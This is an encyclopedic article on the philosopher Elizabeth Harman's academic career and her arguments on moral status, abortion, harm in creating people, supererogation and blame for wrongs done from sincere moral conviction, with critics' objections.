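# Elizabeth Harman: career and work in moral philosophy

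## What posts has Elizabeth Harman held, and what is she working on now?

Elizabeth Harman is the Laurance S. Rockefeller Professor of Philosophy and the University Center for Human Values at Princeton University. Her work in moral philosophy covers abortion and the ethics of creating people, the treatment of animals, blame, regret, and good deeds that go beyond duty. She has defended early abortion since her first published paper, in 1999. In later papers, she argues that people who do terrible things out of sincere moral conviction can still deserve blame, and that being unsure what morality demands usually makes no difference to how a person should act. She is now working on a book about things nobody has a duty to do, some of which she thinks people should do anyway.

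### Training and posts

Harman graduated summa cum laude from Harvard in June 1997 with a degree in philosophy and received a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in September 2003. In her dissertation, *Moral Status* (Harman 2003), supervised by Joshua Cohen, she argued that a living thing counts morally if and only if it is conscious at some point. In one chapter, she asked whether an act can harm a person who would never have existed without it. That chapter has the same title as a paper she published in 2004, "Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?" In another chapter, she defended reaching firm conclusions about particular ethical questions without first settling on a general ethical theory.

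Harman was an assistant professor at New York University from September 2003 to June 2006. In 2004–05 she taught a graduate course there with Derek Parfit, the British philosopher who had popularized the puzzle about harming people by creating them. The course covered whether certain ethical theories defeat themselves, whether our attitudes towards time are rational, and what we owe to future generations, according to her December 2010 curriculum vitae (Harman 2010). She had already given a talk on Parfit's puzzle at six universities in February 2003 alone.

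Princeton hired her in July 2006 as an assistant professor in both the philosophy department and the Center for Human Values. She was a fellow of the Center in her first year, held an Old Dominion Fellowship from Princeton's Council of the Humanities from 2006 to 2008, and became a Laurance S. Rockefeller Preceptor in 2009. In July 2010 she became an associate professor and a Behrman Fellow, another Council of the Humanities appointment. The American Philosophical Association selected her submitted papers for symposia at its meetings in 2000, 2006 and 2007.

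Harman became a full professor on July 1, 2016, according to Princeton University's *Board approves 13 promotions*. She received her named chair at the same time or soon after, since the University Center for Human Values' *Annual Review 2016–2017* already lists her under that title.

### The present role

By July 2020 the University Center for Human Values also listed Harman as its Director of Early-Career Research. In that job she helps the Center's graduate fellows and postdoctoral researchers develop their careers and find posts. She had earlier given the philosophy department extra support with job placement in three successive years from 2008.

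Harman also runs Athena in Action with Elisabeth Camp, of Rutgers University, and Jill North. It is a long-running series of mentoring and networking workshops for women graduate students in philosophy. The workshops met at Princeton in 2014, 2016 and 2018, and the sixth, planned for June 2024, took place at the University of Notre Dame. More than two hundred students have taken part, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute, a center for practical ethics.

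Harman edits *Insights*, a series of short philosophy books for Princeton University Press. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's profile of her, which was online by May 2024, the first volume was due "soon". She has also been an editor of the textbook *The Norton Introduction to Philosophy* since its 2018 edition. Gideon Rosen, a Princeton colleague and fellow editor, does not list her as an editor of the 2015 edition, to which she contributed an essay. A companion volume, *The Norton Introduction to Ethics*, was still in progress when the Oxford profile went up.

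The same profile lists two books of her own in progress. *Love and Abortion* is based on the Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics that Harman gave at Oxford in 2024. *When To Be a Hero* is about going beyond duty. *Annual Parr|Bioethics Joint Lecturer*, UNC Bioethics' notice for a January 2026 lecture at the University of North Carolina, still called it her current project.

### Five research projects

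On her website, Harman sorts her research into five overlapping projects. The oldest concerns moral status, harm and procreation. A being has moral status when harms and benefits to it give other people moral reasons for that being's own sake. A dog plausibly has moral status and a car doesn't, even though smashing a car can wrong its owner. The project began with "Creation Ethics", a 1999 paper on abortion that she published four years before finishing her doctorate. "The Potentiality Problem" followed in 2003. In 2007 she published "Sacred Mountains and Beloved Fetuses", on whether loving or worshipping something can give it moral status, and a paper comparing stem cell research with abortion. "Harming as Causing Harm" appeared in 2009, and a chapter on animal pain and death in 2011.

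A second project deals with moral ignorance and uncertainty, and it depends on distinguishing whether an act was wrong from whether the person who did it is blameworthy. In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Harman (2011) gives the example of Anne, who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee thinking it is sugar. Anne has poisoned Bill but may still be blameless. Her ignorance exculpates her, meaning that it removes the blame without making the act any less wrong. The paper itself is about people whose ignorance concerns right and wrong. A companion piece, *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty* (Harman, 2015), is about people who are unsure. Someone might have a credence, or degree of confidence, of 90 percent that an act is harmless and 10 percent that it is gravely wrong, and the question is whether these credences should affect what the person does.

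Harman's work on regret starts from a common thought, "I'll be glad I did it, so I should do it." She thinks this is often good reasoning, but that it fails in some important cases because people reasonably become attached to the way things turned out. The main paper is "'I'll Be Glad I Did It' Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires" (2009). Harman had presented versions of it since 2005, under titles that included two applications, that curing deafness isn't wrong and that aborting you or me wouldn't have been wrong. In the second case, you are glad to exist, but it doesn't follow that your mother had to continue the pregnancy. As part of the same project, Harman considers the puzzle of why people wish they could die later than they will but don't wish they had been born sooner.

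Harman has also written on moral epistemology, the study of how anyone comes to know what is right. In "Is It Reasonable to 'Rely on Intuitions' in Ethics?", her contribution to the 2015 Norton textbook, she argues that there is nothing wrong with doing so. This matters for the rest of her work because many of her arguments consist of a short invented case and a judgment about it, and a reader who distrusts such judgments will get much less out of them.

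### *When To Be a Hero*

Harman's remaining project, the one behind her current book, is about supererogatory acts, which are morally good but more than morality requires. *Morality Within the Realm of the Morally Permissible* (Harman 2015) gives a dramatic example, entering a burning building to save a child, and a small one, asking a crying stranger in a hostel whether he wants to talk. In both cases, helping is morally better than walking on, but walking on is allowed.

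Harman (2016), in *Morally Permissible Moral Mistakes*, argues that some such acts are not simply optional. She calls an act a moral mistake if the person should not do it, all things considered, and moral reasons settle this. The things considered include the person's own sleep, money and plans. "Moral reasons" here means reasons to do with other people; otherwise a purely self-regarding lapse, such as skipping a night's toothbrushing, might too easily count as a moral mistake. Harman thinks most moral philosophers have assumed that every moral mistake is wrong. She holds that some are morally permissible.

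Her main example is Amanda, a philosophy professor with a two-year-old who will wake her early. At 11pm a student, Joe, emails her the third draft of a paper due at noon the next day. Amanda has commented on both earlier drafts. Joe is struggling but close to a breakthrough, and if he fails the class he will lose his scholarship and have to leave. Comments would take half an hour, and Amanda has no obligation to write them (some professors never comment on drafts). She thinks it over, concludes "I should do it!", and writes them. Harman claims that Amanda could be right. If so, going to bed would have been a mistake for moral reasons about Joe, but it would not have been wrong.

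Harman claims only that some case with this structure is possible, not that anyone in Amanda's position should write the comments. She supports this with the opposite kind of case. Betsy gets severe migraines, feels a headache starting, and has a six-year-old neighbor at the door who wants to sing her a song. Listening would be supererogatory, but Betsy should go and lie down instead. A supererogatory act can therefore be the wrong choice, all things considered, and Harman says it would be odd if such an act could never be the right choice.

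On this view, what a person should do is often less than the morally best thing available. Harman says that the best thing she could do now might be to walk into a hospital and offer a kidney and part of her liver, but that she still shouldn't do it. The reasons that determine what a person should do don't always come from kindness. In one example, Cara has promised to meet an anxious flier at the airport, but her car breaks down, and a repair fast enough to get her there costs an extra $100. The expense releases her from the obligation, but she might still be right to conclude that she should go because she promised.

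The category also resolves a puzzle that J. O. Urmson raised in "Saints and Heroes" (1958). Suppose a woman knowingly chooses to do something supererogatory. She presumably believed it was the thing to do, but then she must have believed it was required, not beyond her duty. It seems to follow that nobody can perform a supererogatory act while understanding what it is, and the special praise such people get seems misplaced. Harman replies that the argument confuses what morality requires with what all of a person's reasons, taken together, require. Amanda can believe that her reasons taken together call for helping Joe while knowing that it would be morally permissible to sleep.

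If Amanda does go to sleep, Harman thinks she is open to moral criticism because she responded badly to moral reasons. But she isn't blameworthy, and Joe shouldn't resent her. Some resentment is fair for other permissible mistakes. For example, taking the best seat on a train when that stops a couple from sitting together is plausibly bad but not wrong. A 2023 article by Julius Schönherr, listed on PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for the 2016 paper, takes up the idea of criticism without blame and argues that it needs a theory separate from the theory of blame.

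Harman has applied the category of permissible moral mistakes to two practices. "Eating Meat as a Morally Permissible Moral Mistake" (2015) starts from the behavior of vegetarians who avoid meat for moral reasons but happily eat with people who are eating it. Their silence would be hard to explain if they thought their friends were doing something wrong, but it makes sense if they think eating meat is a permissible mistake. Harman offers this as an available explanation without insisting that it is the best one, and there are others. Tyler Doggett argued in 2022 that it is sometimes permissible to let others do wrong, and a vegetarian who agreed could think eating meat is wrong and still not object.

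The other application, "Gamete Donation as a Laudable Moral Mistake", is stranger. Harman lists it as forthcoming on *When To Be a Hero*, her web page on the book. She holds that anonymous sperm and egg donors do something good and praiseworthy that they still shouldn't do. They have moral reasons to be available to their genetic children and to have real relationships with them, and anonymity sets them up to do neither. This view commits Harman to saying that declining to donate is the morally better choice, even though donating goes beyond duty and declining doesn't. She acknowledges in the 2016 paper that this is a surprising further claim, and she doesn't defend it there.

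The most serious challenge to the whole idea comes from philosophers who think reasons often leave a choice open. In a 2012 article, Joshua Gert distinguished a reason's power to justify an act from its power to require it. A daughter's delight in cupcakes can make it reasonable to bake some without making it a mistake not to. Perhaps Joe's scholarship similarly makes it sensible for Amanda to stay up, while going to bed remains just as sensible. In that case, she makes no mistake of any kind if she sleeps.

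Harman replies to Gert that you can be justified in doing something without its being what you should do, and that her cases concern what you should do. On its own, this only restates the disagreement. The 2015 paper gives a better argument, using the example of a mechanic called Hannah. Her customer, Irene, is fleeing domestic abuse with three children and can just afford the repair, but paying for it would mean giving up a night in a motel and driving much longer days. Hannah knows she may charge, but still asks herself whether she should. If Gert's view fitted the case, she would have nothing left to find out and would only have to pick, as one picks between identical cans of soda. People deliberating about choices like this usually think they are looking for an answer, and Harman thinks they are usually right. In her view, we overestimate how often our reasons fail to settle what we should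 do, because we confuse this with, for example, not knowing how events will go or finding two very different considerations hard to compare.

She accepts that, on her view, people do things they shouldn't all the time, mostly without much harm. Some readers will find that too severe, and her list of confusions doesn't show how many choices would still be open without them. But she needs only one real case. Her opponent has to say that every mechanic in Hannah's position who knows she may charge Irene, but concludes for Irene's sake "I shouldn't charge her", has made an error. That is much harder to believe than that some choices are open.

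## When does a living being count morally, and can creating someone harm them?

Many people think a woman who has an abortion in the first few weeks of pregnancy has nothing to justify. They also think a couple who want a baby aren't being silly if they already love the fetus at that stage, since it is the beginning of their child. In *Creation Ethics* (1999), Harman imagines a woman called Katherine who has both intuitions and seems forced to give one up. Fetuses at the same stage presumably have the same moral status, so either the couple love something that doesn't count morally or the aborted fetus counts too.

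Katherine's difficulty depends on the assumption that two equally healthy fetuses at the same early stage must either both have some moral status or both lack it. Harman denies this assumption, which she says everyone who discusses abortion takes for granted.

### The Actual Future Principle

Harman calls a fetus "early" if it doesn't yet have any intrinsic property that by itself confers moral status. Intrinsic properties are those a thing has in itself, apart from its relations to other things. On one plausible view, this stage lasts until the fetus is first conscious. Under the Actual Future Principle, an early fetus has some moral status if it will become a person, and none if it will die while still an early fetus. Katherine can keep both of her intuitions because they concern two different kinds of fetus.

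Harman derives from this principle what she calls the very liberal view, that early abortion requires no moral justification. The usual liberal position is weaker, since it allows that an abortion needs some justification, however slight. Her derivation also relies on a premise she doesn't argue for, that if early abortion needs any justification, it is because the fetus that dies has some moral status. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would have disagreed, because he thought human life has intrinsic value, and that without this we can't explain why a woman might regret an abortion. Harman replies that we shouldn't posit such a value unless we have to, and that we can explain regret without it. A woman can regret losing the life she would have had as a mother, even if she would make the same choice again.

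Harman concludes from the very liberal view that a woman may have an early abortion on a whim, but that it is gravely wrong to let a pregnancy continue without serious thought, because continuing it creates a person for whom she will have a lifelong responsibility. This reverses the usual advice to think hard before an abortion.

The view is hardest to accept in cases of miscarriage. If a couple's fetus dies early, then on this view it never had any moral status. Their love for it was reasonable because they believed it was the beginning of their child, but that belief was false. Harman says they are understandably upset, because a living thing they loved has died and they must start again, but that they shouldn't mourn it as they would someone who mattered morally.

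Harman rejects the "Mother's Intention Principle", which would avoid this result by making moral status depend on whether the woman plans to continue the pregnancy. Suppose a woman firmly decides on an abortion, a friend talks her out of it, and a week later another friend changes her mind back. Under this principle, the fetus would gain moral status and then lose it, although nothing about the fetus itself had changed. If moral status depends on the fetus's actual future instead, the answer is the same throughout its life. In "Sacred Mountains and Beloved Fetuses" (2007), Harman argued that loving or worshipping something doesn't give it moral status either. The handout for her second Uehiro Lecture, *Loving Someone Whose Death Wouldn't Matter* (2024), illustrates this with the line "I love your fetus", since hearing this from a stranger would hardly change what a pregnant woman may do.

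### The Ever Conscious View

The 1999 principle covers only early fetuses and doesn't settle the moral status of those that become conscious but die before they are persons. In *The Ever Conscious View and the Contingency of Moral Status*, Harman (2020) calls it a placeholder for a more general view from her dissertation, which she now calls the Ever Conscious View. On this view, living things that are conscious at any point in their lives have moral status throughout their lives, and all others have none. Animals with any conscious life therefore have moral status, while plants do not. A person in a permanent coma keeps moral status until death, though ending their life may still be right, since it often does them no harm. Harman also accepts that a fetus with a single moment of consciousness has moral status throughout its life.

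Harman distinguishes having moral status from being open to harm. In *How Is the Ethics of Stem Cell Research Different*, Harman (2007) gives the example of a dandelion in her backyard. If she puts a picnic table over it, she harms it by blocking its light, but this gives her no moral reason to put the table elsewhere. She thinks abortion severely harms the fetus, because it loses a whole life as a person. She also denies that a low grade of moral status could make so great a loss matter only a little. In her view, we have weaker reasons to protect fish than people because fish have less to lose. She therefore holds that an embryo's loss matters either a great deal or not at all.

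The argument for the Ever Conscious View is an inference to the best explanation, and it starts from three premises:

1. Some early fetuses are appropriate objects of love.
2. Some early fetuses are themselves the source of reasons not to smoke or drink heavily during pregnancy.
3. Early abortion needs no moral justification, and nothing bad happens in one.

The first two premises each imply that some early fetuses have moral status, and the third implies that the ones that die in abortions don't. Two such fetuses can be exactly alike at present, so something other than their present condition must explain the difference. Harman thinks the best explanation is whether they are ever conscious. To make this view seem less strange, she compares two unconscious adults on life support, one who has never been conscious and one who was living a full life until a recent accident. We seem to have much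 stronger reason to try to revive the second, so perhaps a being's past matters to its present status, and if so its future might too. She doesn't rely on this case, because the second patient's brain may still store a lifetime of memories.

Harman doesn't expect to convince most readers. Opponents of abortion can accept the first two premises and reject the third. The second premise is also weaker than it looks. Heavy drinking during pregnancy is wrong even if the fetus doesn't count yet, because a child will later suffer for it. Harman thinks this explanation misses something the woman owes to the fetus now, but she agrees that we can have reasons not to harm beings who don't exist yet, as her example of Alice will show. Her argument therefore depends mostly on its appeal to love.

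### Does an abortion excuse itself?

On Harman's view, if a woman aborts an early fetus, it never had moral status and she did nothing that needed justifying. If she doesn't abort it, the fetus had moral status all along, and so it seems that aborting it would have been wrong. Abortion would then be permissible for exactly those women who go through with it. This looks like a trick, and in 1999 Harman put the complaint as "you just can't lose!" We normally find out whether something matters before deciding whether we may destroy it, but here the abortion itself would make the abortion permissible.

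Her reply uses the case of Alice, who has promised to have lunch with Betty to calm her before a job interview. Alice then learns that she is in danger of creating a child who would suffer horribly for a few months and die. She can prevent this only by seeing a doctor at lunchtime, so she breaks her promise. Alice clearly does the right thing, but it is harder to say where her reason comes from, because the child never exists. If she listed everything that has moral status and asked which of them she would harm by keeping her lunch date, the child wouldn't be on the list. Harman calls this way of finding reasons against harm the Bad Method.

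The Good Method reverses the order. Alice should first ask whether missing the doctor's appointment would harm anything, and then whether that thing would have moral status if she missed it. Both answers are yes, so she has a strong reason to break her promise.

Under the Good Method, there was no harm-based reason against aborting you as an early fetus. You had moral status then because you were going to be conscious. But if your mother had aborted you, you would never have been conscious and would have had no moral status, so the answer to the second question is no. The answer is the same for a fetus that actually dies in an abortion. Early abortion is therefore permissible whether or not it happens, so performing it isn't what makes it permissible.

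This answers the charge of inconsistency but not fully the worry behind it, because Alice's case shows that the Bad Method is wrong without showing that the Good Method is right. On a more inclusive method, there is a reason against harming anything that has moral status now or would have it if you acted. Alice should see the doctor on this method too. But your mother would also have had a reason not to abort you, because you did have moral status, so the original objection returns. The inclusive method and the Good Method give different results only when an act would take away the moral status of something that actually has it, and those are the cases in dispute. Harman says we should adopt the Good Method for reasons "wholly independent" of her view of moral status. We do have independent reasons to reject the Bad Method, but they aren't enough to establish the Good Method.

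The Good Method also implies that we have moral reasons to create happy people, which many people will dislike. Harman accepts this but denies that not creating them is even slightly bad. Similarly, it would be good to bake a cake for a hardworking colleague today, but it isn't bad not to. The reason to create someone is even weaker, because your colleague exists and misses out on the cake, while a person who is never created doesn't miss out on anything.

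### The video and the critics

Harman reached a much larger audience in 2017, when she explained her view in a short video for *Philosophy Time*, a series hosted by the actor James Franco and the philosopher Eliot Michaelson. The video drew more than 650,000 views and a good deal of ridicule. The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, a Southern Baptist organization, published a response titled *The worst philosophical defense of abortion you'll ever hear*.

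A Princeton doctoral student whose undergraduate thesis Harman had helped to examine argued against her more carefully in Public Discourse. The student first corrected the mockers, pointing out that Harman doesn't think a woman's plans determine the status of her fetus and that an act can coherently make itself harmless. Suppose it is a crime to serve strong whiskey to someone who is about to drive. If a bartender serves you one and it knocks you out before you reach your car, the drink has prevented the driving that would have made serving it a crime.

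The student then raised the case of a doctor who begins an abortion and makes the first cut. If the doctor finishes, the cut did no harm that matters, but if the fetus survives, the same cut was a maiming. The student added that a woman who had second thoughts halfway through would presumably be obliged to go on. This doesn't follow. Harman had already considered a woman who smokes because she plans to abort and then finds an abortion very hard to get. She denies that the woman must go to extraordinary lengths to get one just so that her smoking will have harmed nobody who counts. But Harman does have to accept the odd result about the first cut.

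The student also objected that a fetus's moral status can never guide the choice to abort, since it depends on that choice. Harman accepts that a woman who is unsure can't first find out what attitude she owes the fetus. But the woman can still learn from the Good Method that she has no reason of this kind against an abortion, which is enough to guide her choice.

K. Lindsey Chambers, in *It's Complicated*, is a more sympathetic critic. Chambers agrees that fetuses at the same stage can differ morally and that the decision to continue a pregnancy is the serious one, but thinks Harman misidentifies what makes the fetuses different. Grieving parents grieve because they know their fetus no longer has a future. Their love seems as fitting as that of a couple whose fetus survives, which is a problem for Harman because so much of her argument depends on love.

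Chambers's other main example is a woman who has decided to have her baby but drinks heavily. On Harman's view, she wrongs someone with moral status if the drinking damages the fetus and it is later born, but not if the drinking kills it, because then it never had moral status. Harman thinks people who are unsure of the facts should do the morally cautious thing, so she can still say the woman acted wrongly. But that reasoning doesn't apply to someone who secretly gives a woman who wants her baby a drug that they know will kill the fetus. This would be a terrible wrong to the woman, and Harman would have to explain all of it without counting the fetus as a victim.

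Chambers instead proposes a Relational Principle, on which an early fetus has moral standing in relation to a person when creating it is that person's "productive end", meaning that the person has taken on the project of creating a child. This explains why the parents' grief is fitting and why the drinking is wrong even if the fetus dies. Unlike the Mother's Intention Principle, which it resembles, it gives the fetus standing only in relation to the people creating it, and it isn't absurd for obligations of that kind to begin with a decision. It accounts for miscarriage better than Harman's view does, but it doesn't explain what a stranger owes to the fetus itself. On Harman's view, a fetus that will be born counts for everyone.

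### The non-identity problem

It is harder to explain what is wrong with creating someone whose life would be worth living than with creating Alice's child, who would have had a life of pure misery. In *Harming as Causing Harm*, Harman (2009) describes a woman with a temporary condition that will make any child she conceives now blind. If she waits three months, she can have a child who sees. Conceiving now seems wrong because of what it does to the child. But if she waited, she would have a different child, and this one would never exist. Conceiving now therefore doesn't make the child worse off than he would otherwise have been, and it is natural to think that you harm people only if you make them worse off. This is the non-identity problem. Derek Parfit concluded that the objection to such acts must be impersonal: the world goes worse, though not for anyone in particular.

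In Harman's view, causing someone to suffer a harm is harming them, even if it doesn't make them worse off. Harms are, roughly, states worse in some way than normal health, such as pain, disease, disability and early death. The blind child wouldn't be blind if his mother hadn't conceived him when she did, so she causes his blindness and harms him. A surgeon who takes out your appendix also harms you by cutting you open, but permissibly, because the operation prevents something worse.

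The child also gets a good life, which may seem to make up for the harm. In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, Harman (2004) replies with the case of a man who suffered in a Nazi concentration camp but gained so much understanding from it that his life went better overall. He doesn't wish that the Nazis had left him alone, but they still wrongly harmed him. This is her best argument, because the man would have existed anyway, so the "worse off" test fails even in cases that don't involve creating people. The blind child's mother has even less of an excuse, because if she waits, she will give another child a similarly good life, so the benefits don't favor conceiving now.

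Parfit doubted that harm could explain why conceiving is wrong in such cases. Suppose two women have conditions that would make their children deaf, but only the first woman's condition is temporary. They would harm their children in the same way, yet the first seems to act worse. Harman answers that harm never makes an act wrong by itself, because it also matters what reasons there are for the act. In 2004 she allowed that the second woman's loss might help to justify conceiving if she could never have a child otherwise. By 2009 she had changed her mind, because we can't generally harm other people to spare ourselves hardship. On her later view, the question is whether the benefits to the child are great enough and the harm mild enough. Ordinary troubles don't make conceiving wrong, but a year of agony akin to torture does. She suggests that people disagree about deafness because they draw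 the line in different places.

Matthew Hanser published an objection in the same volume as the 2009 paper, and Harman adapts it to an eye operation. A surgeon improves a patient's sight from almost nothing to a blur. The blur is a bad state and the surgeon caused it, so on Harman's account the surgeon seems to have harmed the patient, even though the operation only improved his sight. Harman replies that it depends on how the operation works. If the surgeon cures the original problem but damages a nerve along the way, that is a justified harm. If the surgeon just removes some of the tissue that blocks the light, the patient ends up with a particular impairment, but the surgeon hasn't harmed him, because harm requires causing the general condition of being visually impaired, and he already had that.

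That avoids counting the surgeon as harming the patient, but it also seems to excuse an angry man in a bar who hits someone with a bottle and worsens the victim's already poor sight. Harman therefore adds that you also harm people if you worsen a bad condition they already have. This is consistent, since she claimed only to give sufficient conditions for harming. But in some cases she now relies again on comparison with how things were before, or would otherwise have been, and the account looks more like a list than a theory. Her answer about the blind child still holds, because his mother does cause him to be blind.

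### The Uehiro Lectures

Harman returned to abortion in her three Uehiro Lectures, *Love and Abortion*. In the first, *Love as the Reason We Need Abortion*, she asks why anyone needs a right to abortion. Part of the answer is that pregnancy is intense and dangerous, so nobody should have to go through it against their will. Harman thinks this answer is incomplete, because nobody should be forced into motherhood either. She raises the obvious difficulty that safe haven laws let a parent hand over a newborn without penalty. Her 2007 paper on stem cells contains the start of a reply. Although nobody literally forces a woman to raise the child, keeping women from having abortions often leads them to raise children.

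The second lecture turns the love premise into an argument against abortion. The argument is that people reasonably love their fetuses from the beginning of pregnancy, and anything it is appropriate to love has moral status, so all early fetuses have moral status. Harman says that our love for things without moral status, such as houses, doesn't refute this, because the argument is about the kind of love we have for persons, which includes concern for their well-being for their own sake and valuing one's relationship with them. She accepts that this love shows that some early fetuses have moral status, but not that all do. The lecture's title follows from the Good Method, on which a couple can rightly love a fetus that has moral status now, although it would never have had any if it died early. Harman treats miscarriage more gently than in 1999, describing it as both the death of a living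 being that one reasonably loved and the loss of the life one would have had.

The third lecture, *When Does Love Make a Baby?*, turns to a new topic, surrogacy. Carmen and Steve are having a baby with a gestational surrogate, Daphne. Harman asks what makes the baby theirs while Daphne is carrying it, and suggests that it may be a fact about the future. She also asks how someone should decide about an abortion when the fetus is someone else's, and why a surrogate needs the right to have one.

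## Is a person to blame for a wrong they were sure was right?

Anne isn't to blame for poisoning Bill if she mistook cyanide for sugar and had no reason to suspect the mistake. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, find little disagreement that innocent mistakes of fact excuse people. Philosophers disagree much more about whether someone is to blame for a wrong when he knows exactly what he is doing and sincerely thinks it is right.

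### From cyanide to slavery

Harman's colleague Gideon Rosen argued in papers of 2003 and 2004 that moral ignorance excuses people just as factual ignorance does. As Harman reconstructs it, his argument has three steps:

1. If people do wrong in ignorance, they are to blame for the act only if they are to blame for the ignorance. Similarly, if a man wrecks his hotel room while high, any blame he deserves goes back to his taking the drug.
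2. People are to blame for their ignorance only if it comes from mismanaging their beliefs, for example by failing to ask a question, take notes or stop and think. Rosen calls these duties procedural. He thinks a belief just happens to us, so we can't be to blame for the belief directly.
3. People mismanage their beliefs either knowingly or in ignorance. If they do it in ignorance, step 1 applies again, and we have to look for an earlier failing.

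The search for a blameworthy act can end only with something a person did while fully believing that they should do otherwise, which philosophers call clear-eyed akrasia. Rosen's example is a surgeon who orders type A blood for a type B patient because she forgot to double-check the chart. She didn't realize she was forgetting, so she is blameless unless she knowingly neglected some earlier precaution, such as asking a colleague to remind her.

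These steps apply to ignorance of any kind, so Rosen applies them to moral ignorance. His example is an ancient slaveholder who knows that slavery is horrible for his slaves, who are prisoners of war, and that he might have become a slave himself if his side had lost. But nobody has ever suggested to him that keeping slaves is wrong. He thinks about morality as much as anyone and has ignored no arguments, so on Rosen's view he isn't to blame.

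Harman first narrows Rosen's argument to a more defensible version. Suppose a woman spoons a powder into someone's coffee, thinking it equally likely to be cyanide or sugar. She doesn't know that she is poisoning him, but she is obviously to blame. Harman takes this point from Alexander Guerrero and concludes that mere ignorance doesn't excuse anyone, though a false belief might. Michele Moody-Adams had added that people often fail to see that a practice is wrong because they benefit from it and don't want to see. Rosen can accept both points and still say that people are blameless if they act on a false belief that, if true, would make the act permissible, as long as the belief didn't come from mismanagement or wishful thinking.

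Even this version excuses many people. Harman's examples include a 1950s father who saves for his sons' college but not his daughter's, and a man who kills an abortion doctor because he thinks he has a duty to prevent abortions. Another is a businessman who has discussed his ruthless methods at length with his disapproving brother and still thinks they are good for the economy. William FitzPatrick had replied to Rosen that such a businessman must have been careless in his thinking, because the question isn't hard. Harman disagrees, because plenty of people think seriously about business ethics, hear all sides and still reach the wrong view. She therefore has to show that careful thinkers can be to blame too.

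### What Anne didn't know

There are two ways to explain why Anne is blameless. She didn't know that she was poisoning Bill, and she didn't know that she was doing something wrong. Only the second explanation could also excuse the slaveholder, who knows that he is keeping slaves. Harman turns the two explanations into rival principles. On the weaker principle, people are to blame only if they believe that their act has the features that in fact make it wrong. The stronger principle also requires them to believe that those features make it wrong.

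The weaker principle is enough to clear Anne of blame, so her case gives us no reason to accept the stronger one. This removes Rosen's starting point, but it doesn't show that moral error is no excuse. Someone could still accept the stronger principle because, for example, people can be guided only by their own beliefs about what they should do. Harman therefore thinks we have to look directly at people who do wrong out of moral conviction.

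Harman asks us to imagine two people, Max and Gail. Max works for a Mafia "family" and believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people when the family's finances depend on it. Gail belongs to a gang and believes she must avenge a murdered member by killing someone from a neighboring gang who had nothing to do with the murder. Both would be ashamed not to "take care of their own". They have thought about morality as much as most people and have listened to the arguments against their views, but they think other people have fallen for a "wimpy" morality. Harman says they are paradigm cases of blameworthy people, because they know they are killing the innocent. Blaming them only for acquiring bad beliefs that later led to deaths would leave out the killings themselves.

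### Blame as a failure to care

In *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?*, Harman (2019) explains these judgments with an account of blame adapted from Nomy Arpaly. On this account, people are to blame for an action when they do it because they don't care enough about what in fact matters morally. This is different from caring about being moral. Max cares a great deal about being moral, but not enough about not killing innocent people. Anne does care about not killing Bill, but her mistake keeps that concern from affecting what she does. The account also allows for other excuses. Someone with severe depression may act in ways that don't reflect what they really care about, and so deserve less blame.

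Harman agrees with Rosen that it would be odd to blame Max for the killing while treating his belief that he had to do it as innocent, but she holds that the belief is blameworthy too. In her view, believing that killing is wrong because of what it does to the victim is one way of caring about the victim. In holding his belief, Max treats the shopkeeper's life as having little value, which is already an objectionable attitude towards him. So Max is to blame for both the belief and the killing, for similar reasons, but his blame for the killing doesn't come from his blame for the belief. People whose false moral belief comes from an innocent mistake of fact are an exception, since their belief needn't show any lack of care.

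Harman's view has an odd consequence for Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, but can't bring himself to do it. Arpaly and others have praised Huck for responding to Jim's humanity. Harman agrees, but says Huck is also to blame for believing that he should turn Jim in. Either he doesn't care enough about Jim, or he has conflicting attitudes towards him.

On her account, sincerity can also make a person more to blame. Kurt campaigns against same-sex marriage because he thinks such relationships are immoral. Louis thinks they are as good as any other but campaigns against same-sex marriage for money, knowing this is wrong. Mark, who can't marry his partner as a result, can resent both men for ignoring what they are doing to him. Harman says he can also resent Kurt for looking down on his relationship, and she concludes that Kurt is more to blame. But Mark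 could have a further complaint against Louis, who knew what Mark was owed and acted against him for money. The example shows that a sincere wrongdoer can insult his victim in a way a cynical one doesn't, but it doesn't show that the sincere one is always more to blame.

Schwartz and Inbar, in *Is it good to feel bad about littering?*, asked 302 people to judge characters who routinely did something morally questionable. Participants thought better of a character who believed the behavior was wrong, but rated that character's behavior as *more* wrong. This fits Harman's idea that moral beliefs reflect on the person who holds them, but gives only mixed support to her ranking of Kurt and Louis.

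### Do the cases prove enough?

Harman says she hasn't argued for her account independently of her judgments about cases. She also describes FitzPatrick and Rosen as at a standoff over the ruthless businessman, because Rosen can simply deny that he is to blame. Rosen can say the same about Max. The argument then depends on how much more confident we are that Max is to blame than we are that sincere and careful people can't be to blame. Most readers will probably side with Harman about Max, but her case here is weaker than her reply about Anne, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgment about killers.

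A few examples may not be enough to show that false moral belief *never* excuses. In *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, Harman (2019) replies by challenging her opponents to say how someone could come to have an excusable false moral belief, perhaps by trusting their elders or by following a clever but bad argument. She says she can then imagine a Mafia killer who got his belief in the same way and is still to blame.

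This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the excuse depends on how a person formed the belief. It works less well if the seriousness of the wrong also matters, as Harman's own milder example shows. George has a pack of Pokémon cards and a Lego set to give his son and daughter. His son longs for the cards. His daughter prefers the Lego set but asks for the cards out of spite. George thinks fairness is essential, so he flips a coin, and his daughter gets the cards. Harman says he is clearly blameworthy, though not for anything grave. Many people would just call him foolish. If so, some of our confidence that Max is blameworthy may come from the horror of murder and won't carry over to every moral mistake.

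### Hard questions and bad luck

One objection to Harman's view is that ethics is hard even for conscientious people. She agrees that it is, but argues that if most moral questions are hard, excusing everyone who tries and fails would excuse an enormous number of wrongdoers. She also rejects the compromise of excusing only mistakes about hard questions. What seems obvious to us was often hard for our ancestors, and some of what we find hard will seem obvious to our descendants. We can also imagine a version of Max who finds it hard to see that killing outsiders is wrong.

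Harman accepts that Max was unlucky to grow up where he did, but she denies that bad luck excuses him. Suppose two people drive drunk and are equally reckless, but only one of them kills a child, because a child happened to be in the road. Harman thinks that driver is more to blame. Max is unlucky in a different way, because his circumstances made him a worse person. Anyone who thinks the two drivers are equally to blame won't find this comparison helpful, but they can still accept her view of Max, since luck in one's character is a separate question from luck in the results of one's actions.

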